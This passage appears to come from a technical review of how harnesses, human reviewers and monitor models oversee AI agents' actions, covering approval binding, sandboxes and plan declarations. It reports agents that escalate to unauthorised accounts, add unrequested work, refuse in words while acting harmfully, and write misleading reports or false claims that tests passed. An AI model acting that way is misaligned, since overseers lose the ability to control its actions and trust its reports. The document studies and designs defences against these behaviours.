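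Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. Reviewers approved harmful requests less often with the event log than with the ordinary prompt, a drop of 22.5 percentage points. Organising the same facts around their consequence cut approvals by another 8.3 points, but this may be chance. After adjustment the difference was 7.9 points, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. Where the harm depended on a chain of several steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with both the event log and the consequence display. A single sentence may be too short to explain how data passed through several files.

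The study was not preregistered, and half of its requests were harmful. People who meet a harmful request once a month would probably be less alert. The displays also contained no errors, whereas a deployed version would rely on software that tracks where each file's contents came from. Hossain and colleagues tested such a monitor, and it detected 107 of 120 violations. When the monitor's alerts, or gaps in its evidence, automatically blocked actions without any human reviewer, the number of runs with a harmful outcome fell from 52 to 6 out of 120 for one agent and from 58 to 7 for another. Each agent also completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate runs.

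### Showing a model reviewer the agent's intent

Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from its classifier so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to approve an action. *Intent Contracts* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a short statement of intent might instead help a reviewer. In the experiment, a strong language model planned the work and wrote the commands, and a smaller model reviewed them.

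The "blind" reviewer saw the user's messages, a record of earlier commands with their exit codes (numbers that indicate whether each succeeded), and the proposed command. The other reviewer also saw the agent's stated goal and a quotation from the user that was supposed to authorise the step. A program had checked that the user wrote the quoted words. Neither reviewer could inspect the computer or read the output of earlier commands.

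The agent attempted 96 administrative tasks, such as cancelling jobs or restarting services, and many of the requests were ambiguous in scope. It made unauthorised changes in 10 runs when the reviewer could not see its intent and in 2 when the reviewer could. But the reviewer that saw its intent also allowed much less overall.

| Tasks and reviewer (96 runs each) | Runs that changed anything | Runs with an unauthorised change | Tasks completed safely |
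|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording, blind reviewer | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Original wording, reviewer saw intent | 9 | 2 | 7 |
| Clarified wording, blind reviewer | 58 | 25 | 32 |
| Clarified wording, reviewer saw intent | 37 | 18 | 19 |

A rough calculation separates the effect of doing less from the effect of making fewer mistakes. With the blind reviewer, 10 of the 20 runs that changed anything went wrong. At the same error rate, the 9 active runs under the other reviewer would have produced

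$$9 \times \frac{10}{20} = 4.5$$

unauthorised runs. Doing less therefore accounts for about 5.5 of the 8 runs by which the total fell, and a lower error rate for the other 2.5. The numbers are small, and the agent did not act on the same tasks under both reviewers, so the split is only approximate.

The lower error rate disappeared in a second test. The original requests used a term for the target system that appeared nowhere on the computer, and in many runs the agent stopped to ask what it meant. The second test added a sentence explaining the term, and the agent acted far more often. It made unauthorised changes in 18 runs when the reviewer saw its intent and 25 when the reviewer did not, a difference that could be due to chance. The agent acted in 37 runs when the reviewer saw its intent. At the error rate without that information, those runs would have produced about 16 unauthorised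 ones, so acting less often explains the whole reduction. With no reviewer, the agent acted in 35 runs and made unauthorised changes in 14.

Every unauthorised change in the clarified tasks came from a request that covered a range of things, such as the user's old jobs for a group of support tickets. The agent had to decide which jobs belonged to the user, and sometimes chose wrongly. Its statement of intent could be clear and sincere, include a genuine quotation, and still name somebody else's job. The reviewer could not check who owned the job, because that information was on the computer and not in the conversation.

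Wang and colleagues also told the agent to write a declaration, which no reviewer would see, before each change. The agent made unauthorised changes in 10 of the 96 original tasks with this instruction and 15 without it, a difference that again could be chance. More than half of the runs in which the instructed agent changed something contained no declaration.

A reviewer is also limited to accepting or refusing a whole command. In a separate set of 30 runs, the agent added work the user had not requested. The reviewer that saw the agent's intent never let the extra work through, but the agent finished the real task in only 16 runs because it did not always resubmit the command without the addition. When the smaller model wrote the commands from the agent's stated goals, it could leave out the unauthorised part, and 27 of the 30 runs finished. None of these experiments involved an agent that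 was trying to mislead the reviewer, so they do not show whether Anthropic's worry about persuasion is justified.

### Checking the plan before anything runs

A model can also review the whole plan before the agent starts. *Building a Foundational Guardrail for General Agentic Systems via Synthetic Data* (Huang, Hua and colleagues, 2025) introduces Safiron, a small language model that reads the planned tool calls, classifies the plan as harmless or risky, and gives the type of risk and a short explanation.

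Real examples of harmful plans are scarce, so Safiron, a model that checks plans for risks, was trained on generated examples. One model wrote a harmless plan and another added a risk to it. The second model could alter a single step, replace several consecutive steps, abandon the task partway for a harmful ending, or change the middle of the plan but keep the last step, so that the plan still seemed to achieve its goal. A third model filtered out implausible results. Safiron learned first from labelled examples and then from rewards. It earned full credit for a correct verdict with the right type of risk, and half credit for recognising a risky plan but naming the wrong type.

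Huang and colleagues report that Safiron did better than open and proprietary models on Pre-Exec Bench, their benchmark for plan checkers. Later results on that benchmark show that a detector can have high overall accuracy and still miss many risks. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested several detectors on it in *TRACE*. One, which they fine-tuned from the safety model Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B, classified 79% of cases correctly but caught only 50% of the unsafe ones. A fine-tuned version of the general model Qwen3-8B classified 90% of cases correctly and caught 83% of the unsafe ones.

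Even a perfect plan checker can find only risks that appear in the plan. In the GPU job, it could catch the elevated account only if the agent submitted its revised plan for review. It would also struggle with a plan that hides a harmful step. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment on code-writing models in which a monitor read only an untrusted model's breakdown of a task into parts. The monitor scored 0.52 at separating attacks from honest work, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A monitor that read the finished code scored 0.96.

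Checking actions one at a time has a different weakness, because a reviewer that judges single actions well may not make the whole task safe. In *OSGuard*, Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan (2026) gave models a user's instruction, the current state of the screen and a proposed action, and asked whether the action was appropriate, unrelated to the task or unsafe. The best model judged 79.9% of 324 actions correctly. They then set up 45 ordinary desktop tasks, each with a safe route and a tempting unsafe shortcut. Without a reviewer, the agent completed 37.8% of the tasks unsafely. The best reviewer reduced this to 33.3%, a difference of two tasks, but the agent completed no more tasks safely than it had without a reviewer.

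### What would reveal the elevated account

A reviewer can notice the escalation in the GPU job only if they see the account name in the submission and know which account the grant covers. In the experiment with four displays, people who saw the exact action without the user's original instructions still approved 43% of harmful requests. Without the instructions, Hossain and colleagues' monitor detected 30 of the 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, compared with 69 when it had them, and it raised three times as many false alarms.

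The reviewer may also need facts about the system the agent is working on. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested Anthropic's classifier with synthetic attacks inserted into records of real coding work. Anthropic then improved the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment, such as whether a code repository was public. The share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. On a set of attacks Anthropic had never seen, the improved classifier caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught.

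Reviewers can recognise some escalations without local records of who may use an account. In one case at Anthropic, a user asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. The classifier blocked it because the role plainly gave more access than the user had requested. But the name of an account on a private cluster may not show who is allowed to use it, so the reviewer would need the cluster's own records.

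The timing of prompts also matters. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 59% of developers who had interrupted agents for changing more than they asked wanted the agent to check with them when it departed from its original plan, compared with 34% of the others. A prompt at that point would arrive when the agent first has a reason to use the elevated account. It would also be rarer than a prompt for every command, so people should be more likely to read it.

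For the GPU job, such a prompt could state that the agent wants to submit under an elevated account, that the grant covers only the assigned account, and that the cluster's records list the elevated account for a different team. Software could fill in these facts without relying on the agent's description, though perhaps not the alternative, which is that the agent can still request more quota. But software that can detect the mismatch can also block the submission by itself, so the person would only have to decide whether to extend the grant.

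## Tying an approval to what is executed

A reviewer approves only a description of an action, and the harness then has to determine which action the description covers. If the description is loose, the agent can do something the reviewer never considered and still be within the approval. Binding the approval to a specific action prevents this by allowing only that action to run. This is difficult because one description can fit several commands, and a command's effects can depend on where it runs.

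### An approved commit

Suppose a coding agent asks to "commit the typo fix", meaning it will record the change in the project's history with the program Git, and the user agrees. Two different commands would fit the wording the user approved. One commits only the file that had the typo. The other uses a common option that commits every tracked file with changes, including the user's unfinished work.

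Showing the exact command would tell the user which of the two they are approving, but not what the command will do. Git can run a project's own scripts, called hooks, whenever somebody makes a commit. The same command might run no hooks in one project, run tests in another, and reformat dozens of files in a third. The developers installed these hooks legitimately, to save themselves work, but a user who approved a one-word correction may find that forty files have changed.

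*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a more serious example. The command "make clean && make" normally deletes temporary build files and rebuilds the program. But each project defines "clean" in a file of its own, and in one of their test projects the definition also deletes the source code and its history. A reviewer who sees only the command cannot tell whether it will do this.

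Deployed software can fail even at the simpler task of running the approved command. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) audited ten agent frameworks and found that several can run a different action from the one approved.

### Putting actions in a standard form

To check that an action is the approved one, a harness must recognise the same action written in different ways. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) gives the example of three requests to send the same email. The second lists the fields in a different order, and the third has a stray space and an empty extra field. Faramesh converts all three to the same text and calculates a hash (a short fingerprint that changes if the text changes). In a test, 10,000 requests for one action all produced the same hash.

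The designer has to decide which differences don't matter. Removing a stray space is harmless in an email but could be an error in a password. Kodathala and colleagues built a gateway, a program that sits between the agent and its tools, with a separate definition for each tool. It writes file locations out in full, splits shell commands into parts and refuses any field not listed in the tool's definition. It also leaves the agent's explanation out of the standard form, so the explanation cannot change what an approval covers.

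For the GPU job, the standard form would need to include the account even if the agent left that field at its default. Otherwise, a change to the default would change the account without changing the hash.

### Fixing the approval to exact content

Let $\Delta$ be the approved action in standard form and $H$ the function that calculates the hash. The approval records $h = H(\Delta)$. When the agent later presents an action $\Delta'$, the harness runs it only if

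$$H(\Delta') = h.$$

An approval to submit under the assigned account would then not be valid for the elevated account, because changing the account name changes the hash. As a further safeguard, Kodathala and colleagues' gateway runs its own stored copy of the approved action, not the version the agent sends after approval.

The hash of a command does not cover the files the command uses. If a user approves "run deploy.py" and somebody edits deploy.py before it runs, the command and its hash stay the same. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, tested a remedy in a system that uses separate components to draft, check, execute and audit actions. Two versions differed only in whether the executing component checked the script's exact contents just before running it. On 31 tests involving altered actions or misused approvals, the check raised the share blocked from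 61.3% to 90.3%.

A script may also read other files, which may matter more than the script. *When the Approved File Is Unchanged* (Hossen, 2026) examined 5,251 commits in 20 public software projects. For each project, Hossen chose a file that somebody might approve, such as a list of deployment steps, and traced the other files that determine what the run does. Of the 542 commits that changed any of these files, 296 (54.6%) left the approved file untouched. One project accounts for 130 of the 296, but the share is still 43.6% without it. An approval tied only to the approved file would have remained valid after all 296 commits, which were ordinary changes by developers.

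The approval could instead cover a snapshot of the whole project. This works well for a single run, but any later edit, even a correction to the documentation, ends the approval. An approval meant to cover several runs therefore needs a list of the relevant files. The agent seems the obvious choice to supply it, since it has read the project and already describes its actions to the user.

Hossen tested this in June 2026 with Codex and Claude Code. Their records covered all the relevant files available to them in 59 of 62 runs. But in 16 runs on one deployment, they chose five different sets of files, and two of those runs left out every file that described what the deployment would create. Nothing in those two records showed that they were incomplete. Hossen concludes that the harness should calculate the hash itself and take the list from a source it can check, such as the deployment tool's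 own record of its inputs or a reviewed manifest. The agent's list can serve as a proposal. The same caution applies when an agent declares everything its plan depends on.

### Single-use approvals that expire

Even an approval tied to exact content can lead to harm if the agent can use it twice. If the agent submitted the same GPU job twice, both submissions would match the approved hash, and together they could use 80 GPU-hours when the reviewer had agreed to 40. The harness therefore has to record when an approval has been used.

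An early version of Jing's system did not make approvals single-use, and it blocked only 77.8% of attempts to reuse one. With single-use approvals, it blocked 100%. The fault was easy to miss because the system's records of the repeated actions looked normal, and Jing found it only by trying to reuse an approval. In the corrected system, the component that executes the action also marks the approval as used, so a failure in a later clean-up step cannot leave the approval usable.

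When several copies of a request arrive together, the system has to check the approval and mark it as used in one indivisible step. Faramesh does this. In Fatmi's test, 64 processes sent a million copies of one request, and the action never ran twice.

An expiry time on an approval guards against changes outside the submission. A submission that was reasonable on Monday may be unreasonable on Friday, when another team needs the processors. Faramesh also ties each approval to the version of the rules and the state of the system at the time of the decision. If either has changed, the approval is no longer valid and the agent has to ask again.

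### Showing the approver the real effect

These checks protect an approval after the reviewer gives it, but they do not help if the agent describes one action to the reviewer and submits another. Kodathala and colleagues therefore have the gateway generate the approval card from the standard form of the action. The card appears on the user's phone, where the agent cannot alter it. Any explanation from the agent appears in a separate box marked as untrusted. If the user approves, the phone signs the action's hash.

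In a test of the card, 15 language models acted as reviewers. Each model judged 23 requests that departed from the user's instructions or tried to mislead the reviewer, along with 11 harmless ones. The models refused 30% of the bad requests when they had only the agent's description, and 98% when they had the card. In one case, the agent emailed a report to the user's boss as instructed but added a hidden recipient that its description left out. All 15 models approved this request from the description alone but refused it when they had the card.

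The card also led the models to refuse 16% of the harmless requests, whereas they refused none when given the description. Most of these refusals were over placeholder text that the researchers had used instead of real messages. Without those refusals, the rate would have been about 2%.

These results may not carry over to people, because Kodathala and colleagues had no human participants. They simulated a reviewer who believes whatever the agent writes. When the agent lied about its action, 54% of attacks succeeded against this reviewer, with or without the card. Removing the agent's explanation from the card cut the figure to 5%. The phone made no measurable difference compared with a trusted display on the user's computer, but none of the experiments tampered with that display.

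*The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) applies the same idea to agents that work in a web browser. The browser draws the card outside the web page, so the page cannot restyle it or push part of it out of view. "Deny" is the most prominent button. The card also shows where each value came from. On the GPU cluster's web page, for example, it could show that the elevated account came from a menu on the page, not from the user's request.

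A card based on the tool call still cannot show what a Git hook or a project's own "clean" command will do. Wu and colleagues' system, Caper, detects these effects by running the command before anyone approves it. Caper saves a snapshot of the agent's isolated workspace, runs the command without internet access, and records which files it changed, which connections it attempted and whether it read any passwords. A reviewing model receives a short report. If the model approves, Caper keeps the result. Otherwise, Caper restores the snapshot and tells the agent why the model rejected the command. The command runs only once, so the user gets the same effects the model approved.

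To test this, Wu and colleagues wrote 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command ran a tool that secretly deleted or overwrote a file. Each task had a twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool.

| What the reviewing model received | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 71.6% | None |
| The conversation and the command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
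| The same, with a model's prediction of the effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, with the observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Without evidence of the effects, the reviewing model could reduce harm only by blocking most harmless commands too. Predicted effects prevented slightly more harm than observed ones but did not reduce the mistaken blocks. On SABER, a benchmark of 682 coding tasks that other researchers wrote, the harm rate fell from 19.7% without review to 6.7% with Caper. The share of tasks the agent completed safely also fell, from 57.4% to 48.6%.

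Wu and colleagues point out that one trial run may not reveal that a tool will behave differently later. Caper also cannot undo anything that happens outside the workspace, so it turns off the internet connection. The GPU submission would therefore fail in the trial run, and the report would show an attempt to reach the cluster but not what the job would do there. For actions like this, the reviewer still depends on the card being accurate.

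### Enforcing an allowlist in the operating system

An approved program can start other programs, as Git does when it runs a hook, and a harness that checks only the agent's tool calls will not detect them. Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AgentKernel*, propose that the operating system enforce the limits. Before each tool call, a privileged program determines which files and network addresses the call may use and loads this allowlist into the kernel through eBPF, a technique for running small checking programs there. The limits apply to the tool and every program it starts, and the system immediately pauses any program that tries to exceed them.

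If the allowlist for the commit covers the project folder and no network addresses, a hook can reformat the code but cannot upload it. The hook could still surprise the user by changing forty files, because they are all inside the permitted folder. Like Codex's sandbox, the allowlist cannot distinguish between the two GPU accounts.

Zou and colleagues argue for this design without measuring its effect, but Jing evaluated a simpler version, an operating-system sandbox with fixed limits. Without the sandbox, 30.8% of 117 disguised dangerous commands got past the system's other checks. Jing calculated from a model of the sandbox that adding it would reduce this to 7.7%. In a separate trial with the real sandbox, 5 of 66 commands (7.6%) took effect, although they were not the ones Jing had predicted from the model.

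The sandbox also stopped 6 of 54 legitimate tasks. The checking component allowed work in some folders that the sandbox did not, so the system approved these tasks and then refused to run them. Jing recommends giving both components the same limits.

### Unwise approvals and extra requests

Binding guarantees that the approved action is the one that runs, but not that approving it was wise. Fatmi designed Faramesh not to judge intentions, because the system must always give the same answer for the same action, rules and circumstances. Binding also does not cover actions that the rules allow without approval. In Kodathala and colleagues' tests, some harmful actions of this kind succeeded under every design.

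Tighter binding also means more approval requests. In Hossen's 20 projects, a standing approval tied to the main file would have lapsed 246 times, compared with 542 times for one tied to every relevant file. The second is safer, but the reviewer would have to renew it more than twice as often, and many of the changes would probably not alter the decision. Approval fatigue could then cancel some of the benefit.

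One compromise is to hold the important details fixed and allow limited variation in the others. A user of Kodathala and colleagues' gateway can tick "allow similar" on an approval card. The gateway then permits further actions with the same tool, as long as they go to the same recipient and stay within limits on the amount, the number of uses and the time. But this makes a careless approval more harmful. In a simulation where an agent tried to use such a permission to email somebody new, the attack's success rate fell from 20% to 0% with a fairly attentive reviewer but rose from 30% to 70% with a careless one.

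A declaration for the GPU job could use the same compromise. The approval would fix the cluster and the account, allow one accepted submission, and permit any job size up to 40 GPU-hours.

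## How far agents' actions match their declared plans

Binding can restrict an agent to a single approved action, but few harnesses enforce a whole plan. The value of reviewing a plan therefore depends on how often agents follow the plans they write, and on what it means when they don't.

### Plans that agents write and then leave

*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) tested three language models on four benchmarks. ALFWorld is a simulated household that the agent explores through text, Mind2Web and WebArena contain tasks on websites, and SWE-bench Verified contains bugs in real software projects for the agent to fix. For each task, the model first wrote a plan. An ordinary ReAct loop then received the plan as text and could depart from it.

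A program scored each run by ignoring any text in the plan that called for no action and matching the remaining steps to the agent's actions. It counted the plan as preserved only if every step appeared in the declared order, but it allowed extra actions in between. In one run, the plan was to take a mug from the countertop, clean it and put it in the coffee machine. The agent also went to a second countertop, where it found the mug, and the program still counted the plan as preserved.

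The table gives the percentage of plans that the agents preserved. The columns for plan length show the range across the three models.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4 | Qwen3.6-35B | Gemma-4-26B | Up to 3 steps | 4–5 steps | 6–7 steps | 8–10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 27.4 | 23.7 | 21.5 | 53.3–91.7 | 36.5–49.6 | 4.8–21.4 | 0–1.2 |
| Mind2Web | 44.6 | 36.1 | 28.2 | 62.4–73.3 | 24.8–39.2 | 13.4–31.2 | 8.6–12.7 |
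| SWE-bench Verified | 25.4 | 23.5 | 12.1 | 33.3–47.9 | 13.3–25.6 | 4.1–15.5 | 5.6–21.2 |
| WebArena | 67.9 | 42.2 | 61.4 | 65.9–84.5 | 59.1–68.7 | 39.7–64.1 | 18.4–52.3 |

The full range is 12.1% to 67.9%. The paper's abstract gives 22–45%, which leaves out WebArena, where agents kept to their plans more often, and Gemma's 12.1% on SWE-bench Verified. The WebArena results are the least certain because the paper's text gives 65.6–69.1%, which does not match its table.

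Preservation falls with plan length partly because of the scoring, which counts a plan as not preserved if even one step is missing. If an agent carries out each step in order with an independent probability $q$, it preserves a plan of $n$ steps with probability $q^n$. With $q = 0.92$, that is about 69% for a plan of four or five steps and 47% for one of nine. DeepSeek's results on WebArena are close to this, at 68.7% and 45.0%. The fall is much steeper on ALFWorld, where Gemma preserved 49.6% of plans with four or five steps but only 4.8% of those with six or seven, compared with the 36% or so expected at a constant rate per step. Longer plans may belong to harder tasks, and each run had a limit of 24 actions, so some agents may have reached the limit before finishing their plans.

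It can also be hard to decide whether an agent followed its plan. Two people judged 100 of the ALFWorld runs and agreed on 71. Their kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was only 0.35. The scoring program agreed with each of them about as well as they agreed with each other.

Most of these departures are ordinary, such as skipping a step or changing the order. An agent that looks in the wrong cupboard, for example, has not exceeded its permissions. The score could also miss a real escalation. Suppose the agent in the GPU example declares that it will read the configuration, submit the job under the assigned account and report the job number. The first submission fails because of the quota, so the agent submits again under the elevated account and then reports the number. Every declared step happened in the declared order, and the escalation counts as a harmless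 extra action.

### Why agents depart from plans

Some departures from a plan reflect good judgment. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) studied 21,120 runs of the coding agent SWE-agent. The researchers supplied the plan: find the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a test, patch the code and validate the patch. When the agent ran on GPT-5 mini, it often skipped the reproduction step on easy bugs and followed the plan more closely on hard ones.

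All four models succeeded less often without the plan, so it was useful even to agents that followed it loosely. But each model also fixed between 11 and 34 bugs without the plan that it had failed to fix with it. Much of this was chance, since only 4 to 16 bugs per model showed the same result consistently in repeated runs. In those cases, the plan had led the agent to write a faulty test, which it then kept trying to satisfy. An incomplete plan could be worse than no plan. A harness that made agents follow every approved step would therefore sometimes make them repeat a mistake.

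Agents also sometimes depart from a plan because it loses influence as error messages and file contents accumulate and it becomes a smaller part of the text the model reads. When Liu and colleagues reinserted the plan every five steps, all four models fixed more bugs. A harness could easily reinsert an approved declaration in the same way. This would help an agent that had lost track of its plan, but it wouldn't help if the agent had found a reason to abandon it.

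Agents depart from their plans to a similar extent in real work. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) analysed 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents on their own projects. In the 2,646 sessions with a usable plan and a record of actions, agents abandoned an average of 27.7% of their planned steps.

The odds that a developer later changed or removed the agent's code were the same whether or not the agent had kept to its plan (odds ratio 1.00, 95% interval 0.74 to 1.35). This suggests that departures were not a sign of worse code, but it does not rule out a link with unauthorised access. The measure of departures was also coarse. It sorted all actions into six types, such as reading a file or running a command, so a submission under either GPU account would count as running a command.

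Agents in long games also do not always carry out their plans. In *CivBench* (2026), a benchmark based on the strategy game Civilization VI, agents wrote commitments such as "Found second city" in their planning notes and often had not fulfilled them ten turns later. As with the coding sessions, the measure does not show whether the commitments still made sense by then.

### Decisions in a fixed field

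Some apparent departures from a declared plan are errors in reading what the agent stated. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, Wang (2026) had language models play poker and compared each model's stated decisions with its moves. A simple program first searched the model's written reasoning for phrases such as "should raise" and took the last one as the decision. By this measure, the decision and the move differed in 26.4% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 22.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

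The models had also stated their decision on a separate, labelled line. When Wang read the decision from that line, the mismatch fell to 0.7% and 1.8%. The earlier figures were higher because the models' reasoning mentioned several possible moves, as in "I could call here, but raising is stronger", and the program often picked the wrong one.

A prose plan for the GPU job would cause the same problem, because it might mention the elevated account only to reject it, and a program searching for account names could mistake that for a plan to use it. A declaration should therefore have a separate field for every detail the harness will check, and the agent's explanation should go outside those fields. The harness should also reject declarations with empty fields, because agents don't always fill them in. A third model in the poker study, DeepSeek-Reasoner, had a mismatch rate of 1.4% but completed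 the labelled line in only 62% of its responses.

The explanation would be a poor substitute for the field even if a program could read it perfectly. Wang asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to write down its estimated chance of winning, the odds on offer and the rule it would apply. In 218 of its 653 analysable errors, the estimates were reasonable and the rule was right, but the decision did not follow from them. In one case, the model gave itself a 42% chance of winning and its rule called for a raise at anything above about 22%, but it decided only to call because the hand was "marginal". All but one of the 218 errors were on the cautious side. The model acted on its stated decision almost every time, so a reviewer would have predicted its move better from the decision than from the reasoning.

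The low mismatch rates are consistent with the results on whole plans. In the poker study, the model stated its decision and made its move in the same response, so nothing could happen in between to change the decision. An agent carries out a plan over many steps, and obstacles along the way can lead it to depart from what it declared. This suggests that an agent should fill in the critical fields twice, once in the original declaration and again immediately before the action. For the GPU job, the harness would compare the accounts in the two statements and stop the agent if they differed.

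### General promises to follow the rules

The harness can check a field for the account, but not a promise to behave well, however firm. Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, first asked three open models how they would handle a conflict between policy and pressure. Each model then faced a multiple-choice decision in a regulated field, followed by a message challenging its answer. Some scenarios also included pressure such as an urgent deadline or a manager's request.

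Another model rated every promise across 5,760 runs at 4 or 5 on a five-point scale of commitment. In the main condition, which also gave the agents a written persona and memories of resisting pressure, GLM-5.3-Flash still broke the rules in 6.2% of runs, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in 5.5% and Gemma 4 31B in 2.9%.

These failure rates are modest, and the choices were simpler than real work. More importantly, the agents made the same strong commitment before runs in which they broke a rule as before runs in which they followed it, so reading the promise should not have changed a reviewer's estimate of the risk. A question about the particular case, such as which option the agent would choose if a manager asked it to skip a check, might have better distinguished the two kinds of run, but Kang and colleagues did not try one.

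Agents can also refuse a request in writing and still act on it. In *Lumen-bench* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that call tools, 8.57% of 16,822 cases with a substantive tool call combined a harmful action with a written refusal or ethical objection. The rate was about half for Llama-4-Scout (137 of 272 cases) and 1% or below for several other models. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) describes an agent that was asked to delete a patient's record "just for fun". It refused, calling this unethical and illegal, then read the database several times and tried to run code that would remove the record. The study used older models and only four tasks, but the example shows why a harness should check the tool call even when the accompanying text is reassuring.

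Taking a position may nevertheless affect what an agent does later. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026), agents that had resisted pressure once were more likely to resist it again. In one setting, DeepSeek resisted a manager's order in 25% of runs with no earlier pressure and in 95% of runs in which it had already resisted a manager. Part of the increase may be due to selection, because the second figure excludes runs in which DeepSeek gave way the first time. Kimi was also harder to correct after giving way to pressure. When it had broken a rule under pressure to save costs, a neutral question led it to correct itself 20% of the time, compared with 62% for violations without such pressure. If declaring a plan commits an agent in the same way, it might make the agent more likely to follow a good plan but also harder to correct after declaring a bad one.

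### Why most departures would be false alarms

A harness could raise an alarm whenever an agent departs from its plan. An illustrative calculation shows that the usefulness of those alarms would depend on how common harmless departures are. The figures are assumptions, although the first is consistent with the results of Oota and colleagues.

Suppose that 70% of harmless runs depart from the plan, that 5% of all runs include an escalation, and that every escalating run departs from the plan. Out of 1,000 runs, 50 escalate and all of them set off the alarm. Of the 950 harmless runs, 665 set it off too. The share of alarms that are true is

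$$\frac{50}{50 + 665} \approx 7\%.$$

A person who investigated every alarm would find nothing wrong 13 times out of 14. Given how quickly people tire of permission prompts, they would probably stop investigating. The example also assumes that the alarm catches every escalation. Under the scoring rule in the plan study, which ignores extra actions, an escalation might not count as a departure from the plan. If the alarm caught only half of the escalations, the share of alarms that were real would fall to about 4%.

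Suppose the harness instead ignores skipped, reordered and added steps unless they affect permissions or resources. It raises an alarm only when the agent uses an undeclared account, contacts a new host, switches to a more powerful tool or exceeds its budget. Assume that 5% of harmless runs do one of these things, and that the narrower alarm catches 90% of escalations. There would then be 45 true alarms and about 48 false ones:

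$$\frac{45}{45 + 47.5} \approx 49\%.$$

The number of alarms falls from 715 to about 93, and nearly half are now true, but the harness misses 5 of the 50 escalations. The share of true alarms also depends on how common escalation is. If only 0.5% of runs escalated, about 8% of the narrower alarms would be true, little better than the original alarm in the first example.

Nobody has measured the 5% and 90% in this example, but sensitive actions seem to be a small share of what agents do. In the sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied, 1,148 of 355,942 actions matched a list of irreversible commands, such as recursive deletions. Even if each had occurred in a different session, about four sessions in five would have had none. Irreversible commands are not the same as escalations, and many were probably what the developer wanted. But a reviewer could look through a list of that length,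 unlike a list of every departure from a plan.

The narrower alarm works only if the declaration lists exact permissions and resources, because a vague entry would cover the elevated account as well as the assigned one.

### What an honest declaration requires

When an agent declares a plan, it reports what it currently expects to do and promises to either follow the plan or notify the reviewer of a change. The report can be accurate even if the agent later does something else, so the number of departures from declared plans does not measure dishonesty.

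Philosophers disagree about whether language models have intentions that a report could misstate. A disclosure scheme can avoid this question by judging declarations by what they lead a reviewer to believe. A declaration is then honest if, as far as the agent's information allows, it leaves the reviewer with no false belief about anything that would affect the decision. A true statement can fail this test, as when an agent says only that it will submit a job before the deadline but already plans to use an account with elevated permissions.

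The standard requires more than a list of steps. If the agent has reason to think its quota may be too small, it should say so and state what it would do in that case. It should also label its guesses. It does not have to list every remote possibility, because a long list would hide the important ones. A reasonable limit is to include the possible steps that would need access or resources beyond the grant.

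An honest agent should also not promise things it cannot do. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, call a promise empty if nothing in the agent's tools or surrounding software could carry it out when the time comes. For example, a chatbot may promise a reminder for tomorrow although it runs only when the user writes to it. In their tests, four small open models gave a failing answer in 45.9% of cases when they had no tools and no description of their own limits. These failures included false claims that the reminder was already set. GPT-6.1 Sol failed in 4.4% of cases, but it also judged the answers.

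A declaration for the GPU job could easily contain an empty promise. The agent might write "I will cancel the job when it reaches 40 GPU-hours", but it cannot do so if it stops running after it submits the job. It might also write "The cluster team will raise the quota by noon", though it cannot commit the team to that. The agent can secure the first promise by setting a time limit in the submission, so that the cluster stops the job itself. Tang and colleagues call a promise anchored when the agent has made the tool call that will carry it out.

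When the open models had no means of keeping the promise, telling them what their software could do cut their failures nearly in half. It made no difference when they had a scheduling tool but failed to use it. Using separate software to check for empty promises, and having any answer that contained one rewritten, worked better. The harness is well placed to make this check because whether the agent will still be running in an hour depends on the harness.

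Honesty requires different things of an agent depending on why it left a step out.

If the agent did not foresee the step, it declared its plan honestly, but it must tell the reviewer once it intends to do something else. The reviewer still believes that the job will run under the assigned account, so using the other account without notice would exploit a belief that the agent created. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), a study of negotiation between agents, similarly counts a broken commitment as abandonment only if the partner could plausibly have relied on it and the agent did not first revise, retract or renegotiate it. By this definition, an agent that stops and amends its declaration has not abandoned it.

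If the agent foresaw the step but left it out of the plan as trivial, it may have been sincere and still have misled the reviewer. Whether a step is trivial depends on what the reviewer is deciding, and the agent may misjudge this. If the form has a field for the account, the agent knows the reviewer cares about it, and an incorrect entry is a false statement.

If the agent hid the step, it was dishonest even if everything it declared was true. A harness that blocks undeclared steps would block the step in all three cases, and investigators can consider the reason later, when they have the agent's full record and perhaps other runs to compare.

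That record should be the log of tool calls, not the agent's own summary. In the coding sessions, agents mentioned only about one in eleven of their actions in their final reports. An agent's report resembled what it had done when it had followed its plan, but the further it had departed from the plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan instead. A reviewer who relied on the report would therefore be least likely to learn of a departure when it was largest. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich do not claim that the mismatch is deliberate, and a habit of writing tidy summaries could explain it. Other reports were wrong about results. In one, the agent claimed that all tests had passed, though it had only searched the test files and never run them.

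### Training agents to win approval

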